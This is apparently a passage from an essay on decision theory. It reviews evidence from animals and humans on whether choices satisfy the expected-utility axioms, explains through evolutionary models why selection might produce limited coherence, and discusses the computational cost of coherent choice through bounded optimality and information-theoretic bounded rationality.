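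The curves did not cross, and they predicted choices that the researchers had not used to draw them. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and held when the number of bundles on offer changed. The utility function is therefore compact and predictive within this task, which meets two of the three conditions for a faithful representation. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* offers some support for the third. It reports that signals in the brains of two macaques followed such curves, but this doesn't show that the signals caused the choices.

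Other experiments tested the axioms about risk. To test continuity, researchers can offer a monkey a sure small drink or a gamble on a large one, and raise the chance of winning until it picks each option half the time. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues found that monkeys satisfied the axiom (*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, 2021).

Animals can't easily violate continuity when the rewards are juice, however. If an animal refuses the gamble when it can't win, accepts it when it can't lose, and changes its behaviour gradually as the odds improve, then at some odds it must choose the gamble half the time. The controversial cases involve outcomes such as death, which no such experiment includes.

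Monkeys did worse on the independence axiom. In the *Risky choice* experiments, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices in two kinds of test. In a common-consequence test, as in Allais's choices, the researchers change a part that both options share. In a common-ratio test, they multiply the chances of winning in both options by the same fraction. Neither change should affect which option an expected-utility maximiser prefers. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences, perhaps because they had so much practice, but the strength of their preferences often changed substantially.

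Some of these changes could occur without violating independence. Suppose a monkey follows the Boltzmann rule and picks the safer option 80% of the time. Dividing every chance of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the rule predicts that the monkey will pick the safer option only 59% of the time. This explanation doesn't work for a common-consequence test, where the difference in expected utility stays the same. *Risky choice* also compared formal models, and a model in which monkeys misjudge probabilities fitted the choices better than expected utility did.

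In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested the independence axiom in both species and found that the two made comparable risky choices.

### Allais's choices in numbers

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported results from a version of Allais's choices with hypothetical payoffs in Israeli pounds. Of 72 people, 82% chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the researchers removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

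No utility function fits both majority choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Choosing the safe option in the first problem means that

u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400), and so 0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500).

The second problem offers a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Choosing the latter means that

0.33 u(2500) > 0.34 u(2400),

which is the opposite. The contradiction does not depend on how much anyone values money, so neither a ceiling on utility nor a dislike of risk can remove it.

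Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people weight outcomes by a distorted version of their probabilities. The drop from a 100% to a 99% chance of winning feels larger than the drop from 34% to 33%, so people pay more to avoid it. The monkeys' choices fitted a later version of this theory. Such an agent can still rank every gamble by a single number, so its preferences can be complete and transitive. It violates only independence, in a predictable way.

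Some evidence against independence in people is less clear. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) studied the common-ratio effect, in which people switch towards the riskier option when all the chances of winning shrink. When 900 participants valued the options instead of choosing between them, they showed no systematic preference of this kind. The same people did show the effect when they chose, but the researchers explain how noise alone could have produced it.

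### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Tversky looked for intransitive preferences in 1969. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rises as the prize falls:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

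Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. People who ignored the small difference in chances would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference between a and e was easy to see, so they might prefer e to a. Most of the eight participants showed such a cycle. But Tversky had selected them from 18 students because they showed signs of it in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles are possible but does not show that they are common.

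Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged Tversky's evidence for cyclic preferences in 2011. Tversky inferred a cycle from how often people made each choice over 20 repetitions, but preferences may vary between repetitions. Suppose someone ranks three options a, b, c a third of the time, b, c, a another third, and c, a, b the rest. Each ranking is transitive, yet she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each.

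Suppose a person's ranking of A, B and C varies but is always transitive. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so the rates at which she makes these three choices can't add up to more than 2. Rates of 75% each would add up to 2.25, which would show that she is sometimes intransitive. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests like this to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with transitive preferences that varied.

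The conditions tested in the reanalysis are lenient for three options, where two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy them, but much stricter for five. More importantly, the reanalysis supports transitivity only at each moment. VNM-coherence across the whole experiment would require one fixed utility function, and someone whose ranking keeps changing doesn't have one.

### Small bets and large ones

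The economist Matthew Rabin (2000) found a different problem, which arises if we assume that people care about their total wealth. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she is, the next $110 must be worth less to her than the last $100. If each extra dollar is also worth no more than the one before, a dollar gained once she is $210 richer is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar today. The same applies to each further $210, so once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is now.

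Her utility therefore has a very low ceiling. No amount of money would be worth more to her than 2,310 times what one more dollar is worth to her now. Rabin showed that she would have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people would turn down the small bet, but almost nobody would turn down the large one if the prize were a billion dollars.

These choices violate no axiom by themselves, because the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. If the outcomes are gains and losses relative to her current wealth, she can dislike small losses without being absurdly cautious about large gains. But her preferences then depend on a state, her reference point, and we should ask whether that is legitimate, as we did with hunger.

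Researchers can set a reference point independently. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing, and 84% took the certain 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The reference point therefore predicts behaviour, but a different description is enough to change it, which is not true of hunger. A utility function that includes the reference point can describe people's choices, but those choices will still depend on how someone else words the question.

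### Some people are more consistent than others

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave the revealed-preference test to 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The price of putting money into each account varied between decisions.

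The average score on Afriat's index was 0.88, so a typical participant's choices would fit a utility function if we allowed for wasting about 12% of the budget. Younger people, men, and people with more education or income were more consistent. Households in which the participant scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. This may be because consistent people make better financial decisions, but wealth, or something that comes with it, could also make people more consistent.

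A perfect score would not have shown that someone maximises expected utility. GARP requires only that some function of the two payments fit the choices, so a person who distorts probabilities in the way Kahneman and Tversky proposed can satisfy it in every decision.

### The pattern across species

How consistently an organism chooses depends at least as much on the task as on the species. Consistency doesn't increase steadily from simple organisms to complex ones: a slime mould can rank foods transitively, and educated people violate independence. Slime moulds choose well when options differ in one respect, and monkeys with long practice make consistent trade-offs between drinks. Most failures occur when an animal or person has to weigh one kind of advantage against another, such as food against danger or the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Changes in hunger or in preferences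 over time may account for some apparent failures of transitivity.

Of the four axioms, independence has the worst experimental record. In common-consequence tests, monkeys' and people's preferences shift when independence requires them to stay the same, and a model with distorted probabilities predicts these shifts better than expected utility plus noise. Continuity has passed only easy tests, and completeness has hardly been tested.

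The evidence for consistency comes mostly from narrow settings, with two foods or two drinks, and sometimes only from averages over many animals. A single utility function can accurately describe choices within such a setting. But none of the experiments shows that the function that predicts a monkey's choice of drinks also predicts how it trades drinks against safety, companions or sleep.

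## Why would natural selection build agents with limited coherence?

The inconsistencies in the animal experiments are puzzling if natural selection shaped the way animals choose. An animal with circular preferences should leave fewer descendants than one that ranks its options by their effect on fitness, meaning its expected reproductive success. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Martens and Huneman, 2017) sets out the argument that selection should produce rational choosers because selection and rational choice both maximise something. Many biologists treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. But *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) points out that the idea that selection itself maximises fitness has a poor reputation among population geneticists.

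### From fitness to preferences

No animal can know how many descendants an action will bring. It inherits simpler tendencies, such as a taste for sugar or a fear of heights, which served its ancestors well in the situations they met. If two tendencies lead to the same behaviour in all those situations, selection can't favour one over the other, even if one would produce circular choices in a situation that never arose. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, make the related point that reproductive success depends on how a rule of behaviour performs overall, so a rule that selection favours may still produce some bad decisions.

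Fitness can also be an inconsistent target. If one microbial strain has a 10% advantage over a reference strain and another has a 4% advantage, the first should have a 6% advantage over the second. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports clear departures from such predictions in several strain combinations, typically around 20% in either direction. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes yeast cells that carried a "killer" virus. Selection acted on the viruses within each cell as well as on the cells, and the evolved populations became less fit than their ancestors.

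### Betting on the weather

Even when fitness is well defined, maximising it can require an animal to behave at random. Imagine an insect that can hatch early or late in spring. An early hatcher leaves three surviving offspring in a mild spring and none in a frosty one. A late hatcher leaves one either way. Mild and frosty springs are equally common, and the insect can't predict which is coming.

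Early hatching yields 1.5 offspring on average and late hatching only 1. But a strain that always hatches early will die out in the first frosty spring, and a strain that always hatches late will never grow. Now suppose that each insect in a third strain hatches early with a probability of ¼. The strain multiplies by

¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5 in a mild spring, and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75 in a frosty one.

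Over one spring of each kind it grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. After fifty of each it is about 360 times its original size, and no other probability would make it grow faster.

Populations grow by multiplication, so in the long run selection favours the strain with the highest average logarithm of yearly growth. In 1982 William Cooper and Robert Kaplan argued that this can favour what they called adaptive coin-flipping, also known as bet-hedging. In *How Animals Play the Odds*, McInerney traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Cohen and compares it to buying insurance, since the lineage gives up some success in good years to survive bad ones.

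If we treat the individual insect as the agent, the coin toss conflicts with the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers hatching late to hatching early must also prefer it to any mixture of the two, and an agent that is indifferent has no reason to prefer a mixture. Yet here a mixture does better than hatching only early or only late. The conflict disappears if we treat the strain as the agent and the logarithm of its growth as its utility, because splitting the strain's members between early and late hatching is then a distinct option with its own results in each kind of spring.

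This depends on all the insects facing the same weather. If frost struck each one independently, a large strain of early hatchers would grow by a factor of about 1.5 every year, and selection would favour always hatching early. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* draws the same contrast and uses shared risk to explain probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is correct. If a light is red 70% of the time, someone who guesses "red" 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses "red" will be right 70% of the time. In a random utility model, such variation would count as error, but in the insects it makes the strain successful.

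### Food that won't wait

An animal can also make circular choices without randomness. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) modelled an animal that maximises its rate of food gain when an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. They found that such an animal can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

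In a simplified example, a bird has ten minutes to feed and eats one item at a time. It knows how long each item will remain if it eats something else first.

| Food | Amount | Time needed to eat it | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 g | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 4 g | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| C | 8 g | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

If A and B are available, the bird should start with A. It finishes A after four minutes, while B is still there, so it can eat both and get 9 grams. If it started with B, A would be gone and it would get only 4 grams. If B and C are available, it should start with B, because it can then eat C as well and get 12 grams. Starting with C would give it only 8. If A and C are available, it can have only one of them, so it should take C, which is larger.

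The bird therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three are available, it should start with B and then eat C. Adding C switches its first pick from A to B, even though C isn't its first pick.

The bird consistently maximises the amount it eats in ten minutes. An observer who recorded only its first pick would find a perfect cycle, because their list of outcomes wrongly ignores how each pick affects what the bird can eat next. We can test this explanation in the same way as the hunger explanation. If the food stayed put, the cycle should disappear.

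The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to finish, so the developer can't rule one out just because another would be better if only those two were for sale. However, according to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the model produces preference cycles only for particular combinations of food values and the chances that food will appear or vanish.

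An option can also affect a choice by serving as insurance. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that this can make a fitness-maximising animal violate transitivity. Suppose a bird starves if it finds nothing two days running. One patch has a 50% chance of yielding six berries, and another has an 80% chance of yielding three. Trying the six-berry patch today and, if that fails, the three-berry patch tomorrow carries a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% risk of starving. Relying on the three-berry patch both days carries a 4% risk, so a cautious bird chooses that patch.

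If there is also a patch that always yields one berry, the bird can avoid starving by going there tomorrow, whatever happens today. It therefore switches to the six-berry patch, which yields more on average. When there are only two patches, the one the bird rejects today is its fallback for tomorrow, so the value of choosing a patch depends on what the other patch is. This is how the cycles arise.

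A rule that ignores the axioms can sometimes do better than one that follows them. *Can irrational behaviour maximise fitness?* compares economically rational strategies with trade-off contrasts, in which the exchange rates between goods that an animal has met before affect its current choices. In the comparison, the options fluctuated and the animal was uncertain about what would come next. Under some conditions the trade-off rule achieved higher fitness, perhaps because past exchange rates help predict future ones. But a rational agent that knew how the environment worked could use the same information, so the result depends on which rational strategies the comparison includes.

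### Measuring value on a short scale

The animals in the examples so far can measure value perfectly, but real animals measure it with neurons, which are noisy and have a maximum firing rate.

In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker asked what kind of happiness evolution would produce under similar constraints. They treated happiness as a tool for comparing actions, and assumed that it has a maximum and a minimum and that an agent can't distinguish two actions if their expected happiness is too similar. They showed that the best tool measures success relative to a benchmark that moves with what the agent can currently expect to achieve.

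Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a forager can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. A day's harvest can range from 0 to 1,000 berries. If happiness rose evenly over this range, 30 extra berries would add only 0.03, and the forager couldn't tell a 300-berry valley from a 330-berry one. In a lean season, it would do better if happiness rose from 0 at 250 berries to 1 at 350, because the same 30 berries would then add 0.3. Harvests of 400 and 600 berries would feel the same, but this doesn't matter if neither is available. In a rich season, the sensitive range should move up, perhaps to 600–700 berries.

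Moving the range can reverse a preference. In the lean season, a guaranteed 350 berries gives a happiness of 1, and an even chance of 700 berries or none gives an average happiness of 0.5, so the forager takes the guaranteed 350. In the rich season, the gamble still averages 0.5 but 350 berries give 0, so the forager gambles. We could include the season in the outcome, as we did with hunger, but 350 berries may be just as nourishing in either season, whereas hunger changes what food does for an animal's body.

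Rayo and Becker assumed that happiness has limits and derived that it depends on a benchmark. These limits do not give the forager a goal it can fully satisfy, because the benchmark rises when the forager's prospects improve, and the forager then needs a larger harvest to be equally happy.

Neuroscientists have proposed a mechanism that would fit values into a limited range. In divisive normalisation, the brain divides the value of each option by a total that includes the values of the others. Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher applied this idea to choice in 2013. In its basic form, the neural activity that represents option i is

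Rᵢ = K·Vᵢ / (σ + Σ wⱼVⱼ).

Vᵢ is the option's value, and the sum runs over all the options. K sets the maximum activity, σ is a positive constant, and the weights wⱼ determine how much each option contributes to the total.

Let K and all the weights be 1, and let σ be 4. If A has a value of 10 and B a value of 6, the total is 20, so their activities are 0.5 and 0.3. If we add option C with a value of 5, the total rises to 25, and the activities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.2. Suppose the animal then chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 10:

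| Options | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 12% | – |
| A, B and C | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The animal chooses B more often when C is added, which violates regularity, so no random utility model can fit these choices. Adding C makes it harder for the animal to tell A from B. As Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) explain, a larger total makes the values smaller relative to the noise, so mistakes become more likely.

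This version of the formula can't explain every decoy effect. A decoy made the slime moulds favour one of two patches they had chosen equally often, but dividing two equal values by the same total leaves them equal.

Louie and his colleagues reported that monkeys and people became worse at choosing between two good options when a third option was more valuable. In 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues tried to replicate the human result in two preregistered experiments and did not find the effect. People did look more at valuable third options, and Gluth's team proposed an explanation based on attention. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that normalisation does influence such choices. The formula shows how an efficient use of neurons could produce inconsistent choices, but this dispute makes it unclear how much human inconsistency normalisation explains. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans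 is explained by circuit-specific normalization* provides some evidence from worms, attributing their inconsistent choices to normalisation in the pathways that detect chemicals.

### When the body has had enough

Satiable goals have a simpler explanation, which is that most things an animal needs are harmful in excess. Its blood can be too dilute or too concentrated, and its body can be too hot or too cold. Animals keep such variables within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis.

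Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine homeostasis with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to repeat actions that bring reward. They describe the body's state H by a list of variables hᵢ, such as temperature and glucose level. Each variable has an ideal value hᵢ*, called its set point. The animal's drive is its distance from these set points:

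D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If eating or drinking something changes the body's state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose water is the only variable, with n = 4 and m = 2, so that the drive is the square of the shortage. The set point is 10 units and the animal has 4, which gives a drive of 36. Drinking two units reduces the drive to 16, for a reward of 20. The next two units bring a reward of 12 and the two after that a reward of 4. The animal is now at its set point, and drinking two more units would bring a reward of −4.

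The animal's working for water in the morning and avoiding it at noon would seem inconsistent to an observer who ignored its bodily state. But if the outcomes are states of the body, we can let the animal's utility be −D(H). An animal that ranks lotteries over bodily states by the expected value of this function satisfies all four VNM axioms, even though its goal is satiable and its utility can't exceed 0.

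The same function explains why one need can suppress another. Suppose an animal is short of two units of water but has enough food. With the same constants, drinking two units brings a reward of 4. If the animal is also short of four units of food, its drive is √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.5, and drinking reduces this only to 16, so the reward is about 0.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. Someone measuring the animal's rate of exchange between food and water would find that it kept changing, even though the utility function stayed the same.

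Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising reward and minimising deviations from the set point lead to the same behaviour, provided that the animal discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. Without discounting, an animal that became dangerously thirsty and then recovered would regain all the reward it had lost, leaving its total the same as if it had never been thirsty. With discounting, the later gain doesn't fully make up for the earlier loss, so the animal does better by staying near its set point.

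An animal with a satiable goal may still act before it needs anything. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared as the animals learned to counteract it. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In a simulation, Keramati and Gutkin's model learned the same response because the response kept the temperature closer to the set point.

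Some evidence also connects the model to the brain, as a faithful representation requires. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses that depend on both an animal's need for sodium and its taste.

### Design or defect?

A model in which selection could favour a limit does not show that selection produced it. In *Constraints on Perfection*, Dawkins describes a long controversy among biologists over whether to assume that any noticeable trait is a product of selection. Limited coherence could be what selection ordinarily produces. It could also be a leftover defect, a result of testing animals in laboratory conditions they did not evolve for, or one part of a strategy that is coherent only at the level of genes.

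The defect explanation fits some results in *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes three odours for which, at particular doses, worms reliably preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The cycle did not come from averaging worms with different rankings. The researchers traced it to single sensory neurons, but they had to adjust the doses to find it. It looks more like a quirk of the wiring than an adaptation, although to be sure we would need to know what the same wiring does for worms in the soil.

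Selection may be too weak to remove such quirks. Suppose an inconsistency affects one animal in a thousand and reduces its number of offspring by 1%. The average loss is then 0.001%. By a standard rule of thumb in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when a fitness difference is smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. For N = 10,000 this threshold is 0.005%, so the inconsistency could easily persist. A crude rule may also leave little room for improvement. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) found that a foraging strategy based only on current energy reserves often does almost as well as one that makes the best possible use of all past experience.

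Natural selection should favour consistent choices when they lead to more offspring. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* reports that flies rank potential mates transitively, and that these choices help males produce more offspring. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose food more consistently when they were hungry, which is also when a poor choice would harm them most. These results are evidence against the idea that selection favours inconsistency for its own sake.

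Some striking failures of coherence occur because animals face conditions unlike those they evolved in. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes an experiment in which starlings chose between options with different chances of a delayed reward. When a signal immediately after the choice showed whether food was coming, the birds strongly preferred the option with the lower chance and so lost food, even though they could not use the information to change anything. A signal just before the outcome did not have this effect.

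In the wild, early information can save time. Suppose a predator searches for two seconds before meeting a prey animal, and a full chase takes ten seconds. It catches one kind of prey 20% of the time and can tell immediately when a chase will fail. It catches another kind 50% of the time but learns the outcome only at the end. If it abandons hopeless chases, the first kind takes an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 seconds per encounter, including the search, and yields 3 catches a minute. The second kind takes 12 seconds and yields 2.5 catches a minute. In the laboratory, the starling has to wait out the delay even when it knows that no food is coming. If the predator likewise had to finish every chase, the first kind would yield only one catch a minute.

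Taste can mislead animals in a similar way. An animal has to estimate how food will affect it before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals work for saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A reward system can therefore be well adapted to ordinary food and still mislead an animal when something tastes sweet but provides no energy.

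The insects that hatch at random are the clearest case of coherence at the level of genes. But this explanation doesn't cover every case, because genes in the same body don't always benefit from the same behaviour. If selection favours different behaviours at different levels, as it may have in the yeast, there may be no level at which one utility function describes the result.

The case for a design norm is strongest for satiable goals. An animal that kept drinking past its set point would harm itself, so we don't need a defect to explain why it stops. Limits on the brain's reward signals are physically unavoidable, and selection can only affect how animals use the range they have. The case is weakest for limited consistency. In many models that supposedly show selection favouring irrational behaviour, the animal is fully consistent once we include its bodily state and future options in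 the outcomes. The limited range and noise of neural signals are a better reason to expect real inconsistency, because an animal with a limited range has to give up some comparisons to make others well.

A more direct test would be to breed short-lived animals, such as worms, for many generations in conditions where a known inconsistency reduces the amount of food they get. If the inconsistency is a simple defect, it should disappear without making the animals worse at anything else. If it is a side effect of an efficient design, animals that lose it should become worse at some other task, such as detecting faint odours.

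## How much coherence is worth its computational cost?

Animals have to use noisy neurons to compare their options. A computer can store numbers much more precisely, but it still uses time and energy for every comparison, and the number of comparisons can grow very quickly.

### Counting the options

An agent with 10 options has 45 pairs to compare and 120 groups of three in which its preferences might form a cycle. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A utility function avoids most of this work by giving each option a number. The agent then needs only 100 evaluations, and preferences that follow the numbers can't form a cycle.

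This helps much less when each option is a combination of smaller decisions. An investor who can buy or ignore each of 30 shares has more than a billion (2³⁰) possible portfolios. If the value of each share to her didn't depend on the others, she could make 30 separate decisions. But a cautious investor has to consider them together, because two shares that fall at the same time are riskier than two that don't.

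The economist Modibo Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows that there is probably no general shortcut. Camara counts choices as tractable if a computer could make them in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. Suppose the agent's decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't mind which share her income comes from. Maximising expected utility is then NP-hard unless the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

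u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of scheduling and planning problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If an investor cares about her total income, her utility splits into separate terms only when she values every dollar equally, so even mild caution makes the general problem intractable.

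If the decisions are not interchangeable, a tractable utility function can include some interactions. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. She can work out the best purchases for each place and then choose the place. These results concern the hardest cases as the number of decisions grows, so a particular investor with 30 shares may still have an easy problem.

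An agent whose choices are both tractable and coherent must therefore act as if it made its decisions separately or in small groups, which economists call choice bracketing. In experiments reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 68–78% of subjects were best described as making each decision on its own, and only 6–13% as considering their decisions together. This fits the prediction in Camara (2023) but doesn't show that subjects bracketed because considering the decisions together took too much computation. Camara treats what people can compute as a separate question from what they will do when a problem is too hard.

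Camara's other main result is that, for many objectives, no tractable way of choosing that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff, however small. Some tractable methods can guarantee a half or two thirds of it, but their choices don't maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. With limited computation, an agent whose choices are coherent may therefore do worse by its own objective than one whose choices aren't. This is the reverse of the usual warning about incoherence, which rests on money-pump arguments that don't account for limits on computation.

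### Judging the program

If no agent can make the best choice every time, we need another standard for a good agent. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They note that a chess program that searched for the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would run out of time and lose. The program could instead look for the best sequence of calculations to make before each move, but this search also takes time and is often harder than finding the perfect move.

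Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the whole program rather than each choice. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would achieve higher expected utility in the intended environments. "Bounded" refers to the machine's limited resources, not to the utility function, which may be unbounded.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" discusses a mail-sorting machine that has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second rule. If they arrive every 8 seconds, it uses the 7-second rule. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second rule has only a 30% chance of finishing in time and earns an average of 0.21.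 The 5-second rule earns 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better.

A mail-sorting machine may send the same letter to different bins at different line speeds, even if it runs the best program for each speed. In Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality, the utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it. A bounded-optimal program's own choices may therefore violate the VNM axioms, even though it scores as high on the designer's utility function as its machine allows.

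### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s, suggested that people satisfice, meaning that they look at options one at a time and take the first that meets a preset standard.

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. Flats score anywhere from 0 to 100 for her, with every score equally likely, and each viewing takes effort equivalent to 2 points. If the best flat so far scores 80, the next one has a 20% chance of beating it, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is 2 points, which exactly offsets the effort. She should take the first flat that scores at least 80, which she will find after five viewings on average. If each viewing took effort equivalent to only half a point, she should hold out for at least 90.

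She may take a flat that scores 82 when the next one on the list scores 95. If the 95 had come first, she would have taken it instead. Her choice depends on the order of the list, but this doesn't mean that her goal is satiable, since she would still swap the 82 for the 95 if the swap were free.

Simon's idea of satisficing describes many people and organisations well, but Russell and Subramanian object that it gives no general method for designing an agent. Researchers could calculate the best standard of "good enough" for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as fixed. Bounded optimality compares every program the machine can run, including those that don't satisfice.

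Resource-rational analysis applies bounded optimality to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask researchers to state the problem a person faces, the mental operations available and what each one costs. The researchers then derive the heuristic, or simple rule, with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of using the heuristic,

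and compare its predictions with what people do. Satisficing is the answer for the woman looking for a flat, but other problems have other answers.

### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a mathematical model of this trade-off. The agent starts with a default policy p₀, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without thinking. It then moves to the policy p that maximises

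Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent's policy diverges from its default, and it is zero if the two are the same. A larger β makes it cheaper to depart from the default. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, the agent follows its default.

Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, and the default is to choose each half the time. If β is 1, the agent picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. This policy is worth 0.73 minus an information penalty of 0.11, or 0.62. Tossing a coin would be worth 0.5, and always picking the better option would be worth 0.31, because the information penalty would be 0.69. If β is 3, the agent picks the better option 95% of the time.

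With an even default, this is the Boltzmann rule, but an uneven default can make a large difference. If the agent picks the worse option 90% of the time by default, a β of 1 raises its chance of picking the better one only from 10% to 23%. A β of 3 raises it to 69%.

β also corresponds roughly to the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one it has seen. Suppose an urn contains the numbers 1 to 10, and the agent draws repeatedly, returning each number to the urn. It has a 10% chance of seeing the 10 after one draw, 65% after ten draws and 88% after twenty. The second ten draws add much less than the first ten, so an agent that pays for each draw should eventually stop.

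*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) extends this to very large sets of options. If one option in a hundred is good enough, an agent that samples at random needs about a hundred tries, whether there are ten thousand options or a million. But the model's cost grows with the logarithm of the expected number of tries, so raising that number from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the cost. A computer that checks one option at a time would take a hundred times as long. The paper leaves the connection with ordinary measures of computing time and memory to future work.

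### Deciding what to look at

Economists reached a similar formula by considering attention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study an agent that doesn't know what its options are worth and can pay to find out. Its best strategy is to choose option i with a probability proportional to

exp[(vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ].

Here vᵢ is the option's true value and λ is the utility subtracted per unit of information, so 1/λ corresponds to β. The weight αᵢ acts like a default and is higher for options that looked good before the agent investigated.

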